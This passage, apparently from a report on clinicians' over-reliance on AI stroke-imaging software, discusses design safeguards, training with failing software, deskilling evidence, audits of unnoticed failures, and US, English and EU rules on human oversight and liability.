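One program finds the blocked artery on the angiogram and another measures the delayed tissue, so software could compare their results. If the angiogram showed a blocked left middle cerebral artery and the perfusion map was empty, the phone would display "Left middle cerebral artery blocked, no delayed tissue: check the scan". An alert for delayed tissue without a flagged artery would also be useful, because the vessel software may have missed a blockage.

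No current product appears to make this comparison automatically. Buoso and colleagues show Rapid images with the affected territory coloured over the angiogram, so a doctor can already make the comparison by eye.

Setting the alert's sensitivity would be difficult. The alert would catch cases like those in Edmonton, where Rapid's map was empty despite a blocked artery, if the vessel software had found the blockage. But Siegler and colleagues found that stray delayed areas are common, so an alert for each one would go off for almost half of the patients with a large vessel occlusion, nearly always without consequence. Requiring a minimum volume would prevent most of these alerts.

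Errors in the vessel software would cause more false alerts. In the test reported to the FDA, Rapid Vessel Occlusion had a specificity of 90.5%, so it would wrongly flag nine or ten of every 100 patients without a blockage. Most of these patients would have an empty perfusion map and so would trigger a mismatch alert. The software also found only 16 of 19 basilar artery blockages, and perfusion maps are less reliable in that part of the brain. If both programs miss a stroke there, their results match and no alert appears.

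Software that looks for blockages on the plain CT could provide a third opinion. In *AI Decision Support for Emergency Triage of Large Vessel Occlusion*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate its sensitivity at 78%, compared with 62% for expert readers of the same scans. They consider this low-certainty evidence and suggest using the software only to prompt an expert review or an urgent angiogram.

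### A specialist over-read with a deadline

A neuroradiologist or thrombectomy specialist could read the source data within a fixed time, such as ten minutes after the volumes arrive. It would make sense to start with patients whom the summary seems to rule out, because nobody may look at their scans again until it is too late. Meanwhile, the treating team could start preparing for thrombectomy, and a decision against it would become final only after the specialist has read the source data.

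The closest parallel to this design comes from breast screening. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists gave second readings of mammograms from 220 women. They could see the marks made by the first reader, either a radiologist or an AI program, and could confirm, dismiss or add to them. For half of the cases, the researchers told them which of the two had made the marks. An over-read in stroke needs the same disclosure, because a specialist who hears only "a core of 85 mL" may take it for a colleague's judgement. The neurologist who passes on the number should say that it came from Rapid and whether anyone has checked it.

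Over-reads mainly require specialists' time. For a network such as OSF, which treated about 2,000 strokes last year, a five-minute over-read of each would take about 167 hours a year, and someone would have to be available at every hour. Over-reading only the scans of patients whom the volumes would exclude would take far less time.

The over-read should begin automatically, since doctors may not ask for one when they need it. In the veterinary experiment, radiologists who recorded their own answer first were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The hospital also needs a rule for what to do if the deadline passes without a reply. The team could reasonably decide from the plain CT, the angiogram and the examination, as it would if the perfusion scan had failed.

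### A required answer before accepting the result

The app could ask the doctor a short question before letting them accept or forward the summary. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think. Useful questions would be "Which artery is blocked?" or "Was the patient still during the scan?", because the doctor can't answer them from the volumes alone. Answering would take 10 to 20 seconds if the images were one tap away.

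Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways to force thought in the meal experiment. Some volunteers had to decide before seeing the advice, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. The results were similar for all three, so the researchers combined them:

| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
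| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs recovered almost half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. Overall accuracy was 57% with them and 56% without. But the volunteers found these designs more complex. On the complete task, only those who said they enjoyed demanding thought improved significantly when the AI was wrong.

The meal experiment is weak evidence for a mandatory question in stroke care. Its volunteers were not treating a patient, and a doctor would gain nothing from an artificial 30-second wait during a stroke. The heart-sound experiment, in which most participants had medical jobs or were about to start one, found no benefit from forcing.

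Clinicians can also start answering the question by reflex. Philips' software displays a warning box at the start that users have to read and click away, and after many patients they probably stop reading it. A tick beside "I have reviewed the images" would show only that the user claims to have looked. A question with a checkable answer is better, but the app also needs an emergency override so that a software fault can't delay treatment.

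### What a two-minute check costs

The widely quoted loss of 1.9 million neurons a minute makes any check look expensive. Two minutes would cost a patient 3.8 million neurons. But a wrong refusal costs neurons too, so the number alone cannot settle whether checking is worthwhile. The following example compares the two losses in patients who regain independence, for 1,000 candidates for late thrombectomy. It makes these assumptions:

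- A check takes two minutes, and treatment waits for it unless someone does it in parallel.
- Each hour of delay reduces the share of independent patients by 5.2 percentage points, a pooled trial result that Zhou and colleagues cite.
- A wrong refusal reduces the patient's chance of independence by 28 points, the difference between the two groups in DEFUSE 3.
- 11% of summaries fail, as in the two studies of failure rates described earlier.
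- 10% of the failures would lead to a wrong refusal. Nobody has measured this share.
- The check catches every such error.
- The software warns about 70% of failed scans and, falsely, about 5% of sound ones.

Checking the source images for all 1,000 patients adds about 33 hours of delay in total, which leaves 1.7 fewer patients independent. Of the 110 failed summaries, 11 would have led clinicians to wrongly refuse treatment. Treating those 11 patients leaves about 3.1 more independent, for a net gain of 1.3. Each wrong refusal is equivalent to about 5.4 hours of delay, or 610 million lost neurons, so the check would save about 6.8 billion neurons and lose 3.8 billion through delay.

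If doctors check only the scans with a warning, they delay about 122 patients instead of 1,000. They miss an average of 3 of the 11 errors, but the net gain rises to 1.9. The next table varies the share of failures that would change treatment.

| Share of failures leading to a wrong refusal | Check every scan, treatment waits | Check only scans with a warning, treatment waits | Check every scan in parallel |
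|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −1.1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 10% | +1.3 | +1.9 | +3.1 |
| 30% | +7.5 | +6.3 | +9.2 |

(Extra independent patients per 1,000, compared with no checks.)

Checking every scan is best if it doesn't delay treatment. Under these assumptions, when treatment has to wait for the check, checking scans without a warning is worth the delay only if more than about one in six failures would lead clinicians to wrongly refuse treatment.

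This calculation does not apply in the first 6 hours, when treatment seldom depends on the volumes and nobody should delay it to check them.

Patients who still have plenty of living tissue many hours after onset are probably losing it slowly, so a two-minute delay may harm them less than the example assumes. The example may also overstate the benefit of checking, because some failed scans are so obviously bad that nobody would act on them, and real checks miss errors. If the check caught only half of the errors, checking every scan while treatment waited would do slightly more harm than good in the 10% row, but checking only the scans with a warning would still help.

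### Delay, alert fatigue and distrust

All these designs could slow a service in which speed saves brain tissue, but much of the checking can take place while staff are moving the patient from the scanner or preparing the procedure room. Transfers leave even more time. Zhou and colleagues cite a registry in which transferred patients had a median treatment delay of 110 minutes, so a ten-minute over-read would easily fit while the ambulance is on its way.

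The team can start the steps that are easy to reverse, such as calling the ambulance or the thrombectomy team, and wait for the check only before giving a drug or cancelling a procedure. But false starts tire staff and may occupy an ambulance that another patient needs. An emergency physician working alone at night can't examine a motion graph while looking after the patient, so in a small hospital the remote neurologist has to do the parallel check.

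Alert fatigue depends on how many warnings are false. In the example above, about 45 of the 122 warnings would be false, which doctors might tolerate. If the software warned about 20% of sound scans, there would be 178 false warnings and 77 correct ones, and doctors would soon learn to dismiss them. A hospital should therefore test a new alert on its old scans before switching it on.

Too many added steps could also make doctors distrust software that is usually right. The veterinary radiologists who read the images before seeing the AI's output found it less useful and agreed with it less often, even when it was correct. Prompts might also make a rushed doctor more dependent on the summary, because they take up time and the pathology experts tested by Rosbach and colleagues relied more on the model under time pressure.

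The best designs to try first seem to be withholding the volumes from failed scans and having a second reader check the scan when the team decides against thrombectomy. Neither adds a step when the scan is sound and the team already plans to treat, and both direct attention to patients who could be denied thrombectomy because of a wrong number.

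## Training clinicians to catch the software's errors

A warning or a second reading helps only if the person who opens the scan can recognize the software's errors. Hospitals can train staff to do this by telling them that automation bias exists, teaching them to read perfusion maps and source images, or giving them practice cases in which the software fails. The evidence is strongest for practice cases, but it comes from engineering students running a simulated spacecraft.

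### Warnings and general AI courses

A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), tested 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to question a model's output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six suggestions. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

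If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, so the loss may have been larger for physicians who read the wrong suggestions.

The course did not fully protect the physicians from automation bias. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may exist because good suggestions helped rather than because bad ones did harm.

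A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave similar cases to 72 physicians with AI training. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each suggestion, based on the judgement of three language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The ratings could flag a particular suggestion as doubtful, which a general course cannot do.

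Knowing about a bias is of little use to a doctor who can't recognise the software's errors. Sánchez cites research finding that gaps in knowledge contributed about as much to diagnostic failure as cognitive biases did, and that training aimed only at the biases had inconsistent results.

### Learning to read the maps

No experiment described here measured how many faulty summaries clinicians caught after being taught to read perfusion maps, so the case for teaching this skill is indirect. Neuroradiologists who read the full maps found strokes that the summary left out, and a doctor who has never seen a motion graph can't recognise movement on one. But those neuroradiologists had years of practice, and a short course may teach only part of what they know.

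Clinicians can open the right image and still miss the software's error. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, studied 88 engineering students who monitored a simulated life-support system with a diagnostic aid. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end of the session, 11 students accepted it. Six of them had not checked all the readings they needed. The other five had opened every relevant reading, but four of these could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that a nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low.

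A stroke doctor could open the motion graph out of habit without noticing the spikes. Trainers should therefore ask learners what an image shows, not only whether they opened it.

### Practice with software that fails

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used an earlier version of the same simulation. The aid raised an alarm when something broke and proposed a diagnosis, two jobs that resemble those of triage and perfusion software. All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. About half of them also trained with an aid that missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them afterwards how well they had detected faults.

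The test that followed contained 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and gave a false diagnosis for the last.

| Error in the test | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

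Practice with missed alarms greatly reduced omission errors at the first miss, though the size of the reduction is uncertain because the study had only 23 students. The students who had heard only the warning caught up by the second miss, apparently because they had learned from the first. In a hospital, that first miss would harm a patient, and a doctor who never heard about the missed blockage would not learn from it.

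Commission errors did not fall. Students who had learned that the aid could miss faults still trusted its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't look for faults more often when the aid reported none. Stroke training therefore needs to include both kinds of failure, because practice with missed blockages may not help doctors catch a false core volume.

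Reichenbach and colleagues found that one early failure can be enough to help users catch a later error. Half of their students saw the aid make a false diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of these 44 accepted the false diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail. The students' stated trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking nearly all the relevant readings throughout.

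Far fewer students accepted a false diagnosis in this experiment than in the 2008 one. This may be because they all first had to pass a test of diagnosing faults without the aid, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

A review of such research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Training is still useful, since practice with failures reduced the errors considerably, though some remained. The benefit may be smaller in stroke care, because the students could disprove a diagnosis from exact readings, while a perfusion map is often ambiguous.

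### A curriculum for two groups

Emergency physicians need to learn to notice when a summary contradicts the patient or the scan, and to call someone. Radiology and neurology trainees need to learn to find the cause and decide which parts of the result are still usable. The numbers below are a reasonable starting point, but hospitals should adjust them after trying them.

| | Emergency physicians | Radiology and neurology trainees |
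|---|---|---|
| Before seeing any summary | 5 plain CTs with angiograms | 30 complete scans, with a pass required before moving on |
| Practice cases | 20, of which 6 have a wrong summary | 60, of which 18 have a wrong summary |
| Final test, on new patients | 20, of which 6 have a wrong summary | 40, of which 12 have a wrong summary |
| Pass standard for wrong summaries | Catch at least 5 of 6 | Catch at least 10 of 12 and name the cause |
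| Pass standard for correct summaries | Accept at least 12 of 14 | Accept at least 25 of 28 |

The six wrong cases for emergency physicians should be:

- a blocked artery with no alert;
- a scan that the software failed to process, so that the phone shows nothing;
- a core of 0 mL caused by movement;
- an empty map in a patient with a small deep stroke;
- a large false core in a patient with a normal plain CT;
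- an infarct that is visible on the plain CT but missing from the core.

Trainees should see each of these twice, along with two examples each of a scan that stopped too early, slow contrast from a weak heart, and a narrowed carotid on the reference side.

In both groups, 70% of the summaries are correct. If the share of wrong summaries matched the 11% failure rate in hospitals, a set of 20 cases would contain about two, too few to cover the main types of error. If half were wrong, learners could do fairly well by rejecting every summary. Learners should know that failures are rarer at work than in the course.

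Some of the correct summaries used in training should look suspicious. One example is the 94-year-old man with a core of 88 mL, whose plain CT in Buoso et al. shows extensive dark tissue in the same territory. Another is the 81-year-old woman with a core of only 3 mL and a normal plain CT. A learner who rejects both summaries has learned to distrust extreme numbers instead of checking them. A few cases should also pair a correct volume with a tempting wrong decision, such as refusing thrombectomy four hours after onset because the core is 85 mL.

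For each case, the learner should decide whether to use the summary, then name the image that supports that decision and say what it shows. Feedback should follow immediately and include the decisive image, the follow-up scan and a list of what the learner opened. Instructors should choose cases with a reliable follow-up scan, because without one they may teach their own mistakes.

The separate pass standards matter because a physician who accepted every summary would score 70% overall. A physician who catches nine in ten wrong summaries has an 89% chance of meeting the proposed standard of at least five out of six, while one who catches only half has an 11% chance. Because six cases are few, a physician who narrowly fails should practise and try again with new patients.

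Emergency physicians would need about three hours for the 45 cases, at four minutes each. The spacecraft experiments tested students only within a single day, so they don't show how long the benefit lasts. Two or three new cases every few months would be a quick precaution, and the results would show whether performance was declining.

### Whether clinicians lose skill

Practice cases can correct a doctor's trust in the software, but daily use could still erode the ability to read scans without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced the software, it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

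In colonoscopies done without the software, endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived and 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points remained significant after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

Loss of skill is only one possible explanation. Poland suspended its screening programme during the second period, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The reason for the examination was unknown in over a third of the patients. The researchers also had no record of how long the endoscopists spent looking, so they could not rule out hurried examinations. The rate fell most at the centres that had started highest, which would also happen if chance had raised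 their rates in the first period.

Even with the software on, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before the software was introduced. Endoscopists may have lost skill that the software only partly made up for, or the mix of patients may have changed. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, so there was no sign that endoscopists were missing more of the most dangerous growths.

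Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software. The experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before that period and 27.2% after it. The confidence interval excludes a relative fall as large as the Polish one, but a smaller loss is possible.

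Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish endoscopists were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, so the effect may fade once the software is gone. A stroke service is more like the Polish centres, because its software runs every day and doctors work without it only when it fails.

The results for the less experienced Norwegian endoscopists are more relevant to trainees. Their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software. When they later worked without it, the rate was 36.3%, but the patients in that phase were older, and after adjustment the rate was not clearly different from the one before the software. There was therefore no clear evidence that using the software had taught them to find more polyps on their own. However, three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the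 study could have missed a modest lasting gain.

Scientific American quotes Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, as saying that there is no established solution to deskilling.

### What would count as skill loss in stroke imaging

The skills at risk are finding a blocked artery without an alert, seeing early infarction on a plain CT, and reading the full perfusion maps without the calculated volumes. Producing the maps is not among them, because that has to be done by software. The equivalent of the Polish result would be a decline in doctors' performance on these tasks with the software's output hidden.

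A hospital should measure this by giving the same doctors equally difficult sets of old scans before the software arrives and a year later. Its everyday detection rates are a poor measure because a change in referrals could lower them, just as a change in patients may have done in Poland. Doctors at a hospital without the software should read the same sets of scans, to show how much scores change without it. To detect a fall from 80% to 74% correct, each group would need about 770 readings at each stage, for example 20 doctors each reading 40 scans. This rough figure ignores similarities between readings by the same doctor.

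A doctor who misses a blockage when the software doesn't flag it, but finds it when the software is off, still has the skill to find it but is showing automation bias. That doctor needs practice with cases the software missed rather than more anatomy teaching.

Trainees who have always seen the summary first may never have learned to read the maps. A before-and-after comparison can't detect this, because it only measures changes in skills they already had. To test for it, a training programme could randomly assign new trainees to read with the summary visible from the start or hidden for the first six months. At the end of the year, both groups would read the same scans without the summary.

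Programmes could give trainees some practice without waiting for that experiment. They could hide the summary from the trainee on one scan in five, while the supervising doctor sees everything and makes the treatment decision. The trainee would record the blocked artery, the affected territory and any fault in the scan before seeing the summary. This would not delay the patient's treatment, and the supervisor would soon see which trainees could manage when the software fails.

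## Auditing a stroke service and assigning responsibility

Training tests show what clinicians can do when they know someone is checking. To find out whether they over-rely on summaries at work, a hospital has to examine real decisions, especially where the summary was wrong. It can use viewing logs, disagreements between the summary and the final report, software failures that nobody noticed, and test cases planted outside live care.

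### What clinicians opened before they decided

Most image archives log who opened which images and when. An auditor can compare the log with the time of each decision, for example when the neurologist declined a transfer or a nurse started the drug. This shows how often the person deciding had already opened the plain CT, the angiogram and the motion graph. None of the stroke studies described earlier collected this figure, so a hospital has no published rate to compare itself with.

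The log can make clinicians look more careless than they are. A neurologist may have read the scan on a colleague's screen, or in a phone app that keeps its own log. It is also often reasonable to skip an image, since a patient who arrives three hours after stroke onset seldom needs perfusion volumes. The auditor should therefore count only decisions that depended on the volumes.

The log can also make clinicians look more careful than they are, because they may open the right image without taking in what it shows, as some of the students did in the spacecraft experiment.

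Comparing how often clinicians open the motion graph for failed scans and for sound ones is more informative than the overall rate. If they open it for 20% of sound scans and 70% of failed ones, something about the failures is prompting them to look. If they open it for 20% of both, they are not picking up the warning signs. A hospital should avoid setting a target for opening images, because busy doctors would soon meet it by opening them without examining them.

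### Disagreements between the summary and the report

The auditor can also count how often the radiologist's final report contradicts the summary. A low rate could mean that the software is nearly always right or that the radiologists are copying it. To tell these apart, the hospital needs someone to read a sample of scans without seeing the summary or the report. If that reader finds 10 wrong summaries in 100 scans and the radiologists' reports contradict only four of the 100 summaries, the radiologists left at least six errors uncorrected.

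This measure works better if the hospital keeps a reading made before the software's output appeared. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* describes a department where night-shift residents wrote preliminary reports on head CTs without seeing the results from software that detects bleeding. A senior radiologist added those results the next morning. An auditor could use later scans to check every report that changed to match the software, and then calculate the department's rate of harmful switches. On the day shift, both doctors saw the software's results immediately, so there was no unaided reading to compare.

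The final report often arrives after the treatment decision, so it may contain little information about how the neurologist acted on the automated summary. If the core is later reported as an artefact, the auditor should check whether the team had already refused the patient a thrombectomy because of that core.

### Failures that nobody noticed

For the most direct measure, an auditor who is not treating the patients checks the motion graph and contrast curves of every scan and marks those on which the software failed. The auditor then looks for signs that the team noticed each failure, such as a note, a reprocessed scan or a call to a neuroradiologist. The measure is:

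unnoticed failure rate = failures that nobody noticed ÷ all failures

The rate will be somewhat too high if doctors notice failures but don't record them. It also leaves out errors on technically sound scans, such as a ghost core, which the auditor can find only by comparing the summary with follow-up imaging.

The main difficulty is the small number of failures. If 11% of scans fail, as in the two hospital studies described earlier, an audit of 100 scans will find about 11 failures. If staff overlooked three of them, the observed rate is 27%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 61%. Even if staff overlooked none of the 11, the true rate could still be as high as 28%.

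| Scans audited | Failures | Unnoticed | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 3 | 27% | 6% to 61% |
| 300 | 33 | 9 | 27% | 13% to 46% |
| 1,000 | 110 | 30 | 27% | 19% to 37% |

To measure a rate of 27% to within 10 percentage points, a hospital needs about 76 failures, which it would find in about 690 scans. At 300 perfusion scans a year, that takes more than two years, and the software may have changed by then. To show that a new warning or training course had halved the rate, the hospital would need about 140 failures before the change and 140 after, which would take roughly 2,500 scans in total.

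Ten hospitals that each audit 100 scans could reach 110 failures by pooling their results. They would have to agree on what counts as a failure and what counts as noticing one. They should still look at each hospital's results, because one service can be dangerous even when the average is good.

### Planted test cases

A hospital can collect examples of failure faster by testing its clinicians on old scans in a separate account. It should never plant a false result in the record of a patient awaiting treatment, because someone might act on it.

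Ten doctors who each judge 12 wrong summaries make 120 judgements in an afternoon, as many as the hospital would get from about 1,090 live scans. But judgements by the same doctor tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the 120 judgements carry about as much information as 57 independent ones, still five times the 11 in the small audit. The set should also include correct summaries, for the same reasons as the training set, and scans that the doctors have not seen in training.

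Doctors are probably more careful in a test than at three in the morning, so a good score doesn't prove that they catch failures at work. Comparing test results with live care still helps the hospital decide what to fix. Doctors who miss errors in both settings need teaching, but those who catch most planted errors and miss failures in live care have the skill, so the hospital should look at workload, phone access and the layout of the summary.

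### The Northwell study as a model

Before installing new software, a hospital can measure the software and its own readers separately. Researchers at Northwell Health, a large American network, did this with Aidoc's program for finding aneurysms on CT angiograms. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) reports that the program analysed 3,856 scans from routine care while the radiologists read them without access to its results. According to Russo's *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans*, independent neuroradiologists decided which was right when the two disagreed.

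The published figures imply the following results for scans with a confirmed aneurysm:

| | Software found the aneurysm | Software missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reported it | 110 | 30 |
| Radiologist did not report it | 55 | Unknown |

The software detected 84.6% of the known aneurysms and the radiologists 71.8%. The software raised 46 false alarms, and the radiologists reported about 11 aneurysms that the experts rejected. The experts had to settle only about 140 disagreements, in less than 4% of the scans, so this design is practical for an ordinary hospital.

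Nobody re-examined the scans on which both the radiologist and the software found nothing, so the number of aneurysms that both missed is unknown. The radiologists reported two thirds of the aneurysms that the software found. If they also reported two thirds of those that the software missed, the 30 they reported would be part of a total of 45, and both would have missed the other 15. Sensitivity would then be about 79% for the software and 67% for the radiologists. The true number missed by both is probably higher, because small aneurysms are hard for both to detect.

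Results also varied within the network. Among inpatients, the software detected 18 additional aneurysms and raised seven false alarms. Among outpatients, it detected only four more, fewer than the false alarms it raised. A hospital could use such figures to decide where to switch the software on.

The study could not measure over-reliance, because the radiologists never saw the software's output. It provides the baseline for a second phase in which they see it. In that phase, the hospital would count the false alarms that enter the reports and check whether radiologists still find the aneurysms that the software misses. The experts would also have to reread a random sample of scans on which the radiologist and the software agreed, because a software error that the radiologist accepts looks like agreement.

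Few stroke services can still measure how their doctors read scans without software. NICE, which issues guidance to the health service in England, reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to help clinical decision making in stroke* (2024) that 99 of England's 107 stroke units already had AI support. But the software companies told NICE that their programs do not learn from a hospital's scans and change only when the companies release a new version. A hospital could therefore run each new version or competing product in the background for a few months, hiding its results from doctors while they continue to use the current one. This would avoid withholding perfusion volumes from patients who arrive late and may need them.

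### How US rules treat alerts and volumes

US rules treat an alert and a core volume as different kinds of product. Vessel alerts come under 21 CFR 892.2080, the regulation for triage and notification software. The FDA explained the limits of this software in its letter to hospitals. Perfusion processing generally comes under 21 CFR 892.2050, which covers software that manages and processes medical images, including measurements that a trained professional uses to interpret a scan. Both kinds of software are in class II, the middle of three risk classes.

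A doctor who treats an alert as a diagnosis is therefore using the product for the wrong purpose. Using a core volume to help select a patient for thrombectomy may be as intended, provided that the scan was good enough and the doctor has read the other images. Misuse of a volume is harder to spot because it depends on whether the doctor checked. Neither regulation assigns responsibility for the treatment decision to a particular doctor.

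### NICE's conditions on human review

NICE allows English hospitals to use e-Stroke, RapidAI and Viz while researchers gather more evidence, and restricts ten other products to research. Hospitals may use the software only with review by a healthcare professional and should keep their existing protocols for reporting scans. They should also make sure doctors at other sites can review the shared images. NICE advises professionals to be cautious about changing their findings in response to the software's output.

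These conditions came from concern about a lack of evidence. NICE's reviewers found no eligible study that compared professionals reading scans with and without the software. Its clinical experts warned that outcomes could worsen if the software led a doctor to miss a diagnosis.

NICE's condition of "healthcare professional review" does not specify which professional must review the scan or which images that person must open, so a neurologist who has read only the summary page might claim to have met it. The requirement on shared images is easier to audit. A service that sends the remote neurologist only a picture of the coloured maps does not meet that requirement.

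NICE also wants data on how often the software fails to analyse a scan and why. A hospital that audits unnoticed failures would already be collecting most of this data.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to supply each high-risk system in a form that lets its overseers understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it (which the Act calls "automation bias"), interpret its output correctly, and override it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems, including hospitals, to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Helping overseers interpret and override the output may do more good than making them aware of automation bias, because physicians in the ChatGPT trial still followed wrong suggestions after a 20-hour course.

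These duties do not yet apply to stroke software. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for AI in medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include software for some public hospitals, have until 2 August 2030. A product on the market before its deadline is exempt from the new obligations unless its design changes significantly, so a hospital could still be using an exempt package well after 2028.

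The Act may not cover every part of a package either. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act would cover a trained program that searches for blocked arteries, but it might not cover a perfusion program with fixed equations and a 30% threshold. That would be odd, because the core volume the perfusion program calculates often has more influence on late treatment.

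Article 14 in its present form may never apply to medical devices. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that in December 2025 the European Commission proposed removing these devices from the Act's high-risk requirements. The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the reform on 3 December 2026. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the committee supports removing duplicate requirements but wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight of high-risk devices.

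### Who answers for a decision made before the report

None of these rules names one person who must sign for a treatment decision made before the radiologist's report. In practice, the clinician who makes the decision answers for it. The emergency physician is responsible for giving the clot-dissolving drug, the remote neurologist for the advice, and the thrombectomy specialist for accepting or refusing the patient. The radiologist signs the report, which may arrive too late to affect these decisions. In the department with unaided night readings, average validation times by a senior radiologist ranged from one minute to almost four hours.

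No clinician signs the automated summary, but NICE says that its guidance does not override professionals' individual responsibility for decisions about their patients, so a doctor can't pass that responsibility to the software. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on the UK and Ireland, notes that courts had seemed reluctant to hold developers liable. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) describes the division of responsibility between clinician, developer and institution as unresolved.

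A hospital can settle much of this locally before anything goes wrong. Its stroke form could record who made the decision and when, which images that person opened, and whether the volumes affected the choice. If the final report contradicts the summary, the radiologist should phone the person named on the form. The team can't take back a drug it has already given, but it can still turn a transfer around or reconsider a refusal.

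Hospitals should also report suspected harm from the software. US hospitals are legally required to report certain device problems, and clinicians can report others through the FDA's MedWatch programme. The UK equivalent is the Yellow Card scheme.

### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who rejects an alert

Fear of being sued may affect whether doctors overrule the software. Michael Bernstein, who led the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, studied the legal risk with colleagues in *The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims* (*Nature Health*, March 2026). They asked 282 mock jurors to judge a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on CT although an AI system had correctly flagged the scan. The patient in the case suffered irreversible brain damage.

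Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes two versions of the case, one in which the radiologist read the scan only after the alert and one in which the radiologist read it both before and after. Nearly 75% of jurors found a breach of the duty of care in the first version, compared with 53% in the second. The difference is about 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33 if the groups were the same size.

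The second reading didn't help the patient in the story, so the jurors were giving the radiologist credit for the effort. The experiment can't show whether they valued the independent first look, the second look, or both, because the radiologist who read the scan twice also looked at it before seeing the alert.

For stroke, the result modestly strengthens the case for having doctors record a first reading before the volumes appear, provided that they look at the scan again afterwards. A viewing log could prove that both readings took place, but a patient's lawyer could also use it to show that the doctor never opened the scan. A hospital should take legal advice before it collects such data under doctors' names.

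Even after two readings, more than half of the jurors blamed the radiologist for rejecting the alert. In the team's earlier work with the same case, jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable if the radiologist had agreed with the AI. A radiologist who wants to avoid lawsuits may therefore accept a doubtful alert and order another test. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that patients then face anxiety and unnecessary follow-up. In stroke, accepting a false core could do more harm, because the patient might lose the chance of a thrombectomy.

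However, neither version of the case involved wrong output, so the experiment doesn't show how jurors would judge a neurologist who accepted a false core without checking it. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second reading reduces liability when the AI fails to detect the abnormality, as with a missing alert.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested how people judge a physician's decision when AI advice departs from standard care. Their 2,808 participants were American adults, German adults and German physicians. The study included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. Each participant read about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy and rated the physician's decision from 1 (unreasonable) to 7 (reasonable).

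American adults rated a physician's decision to give the standard dose 5.45 when the AI had recommended it and 5.03 when the physician had overruled the AI to give it. German adults rated the same decisions 5.24 and 4.94. Physicians rated them 6.03 and 5.79, a difference that could be due to chance. Laypeople thus slightly penalised disagreement with the AI, even when the physician followed standard care.

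A stroke doctor could be judged similarly after performing a thrombectomy that the guideline recommends even though the software reports a large core. The comparison is imperfect because perfusion software reports a volume and usually leaves the recommendation to the doctor.

Bernstein's team found that mock jurors were more lenient towards radiologists when they knew the AI's error rate. A hospital could measure that rate for its own scanners and patients with a silent trial like Northwell's. Doctors could also use the rate to decide how much to trust an alert.
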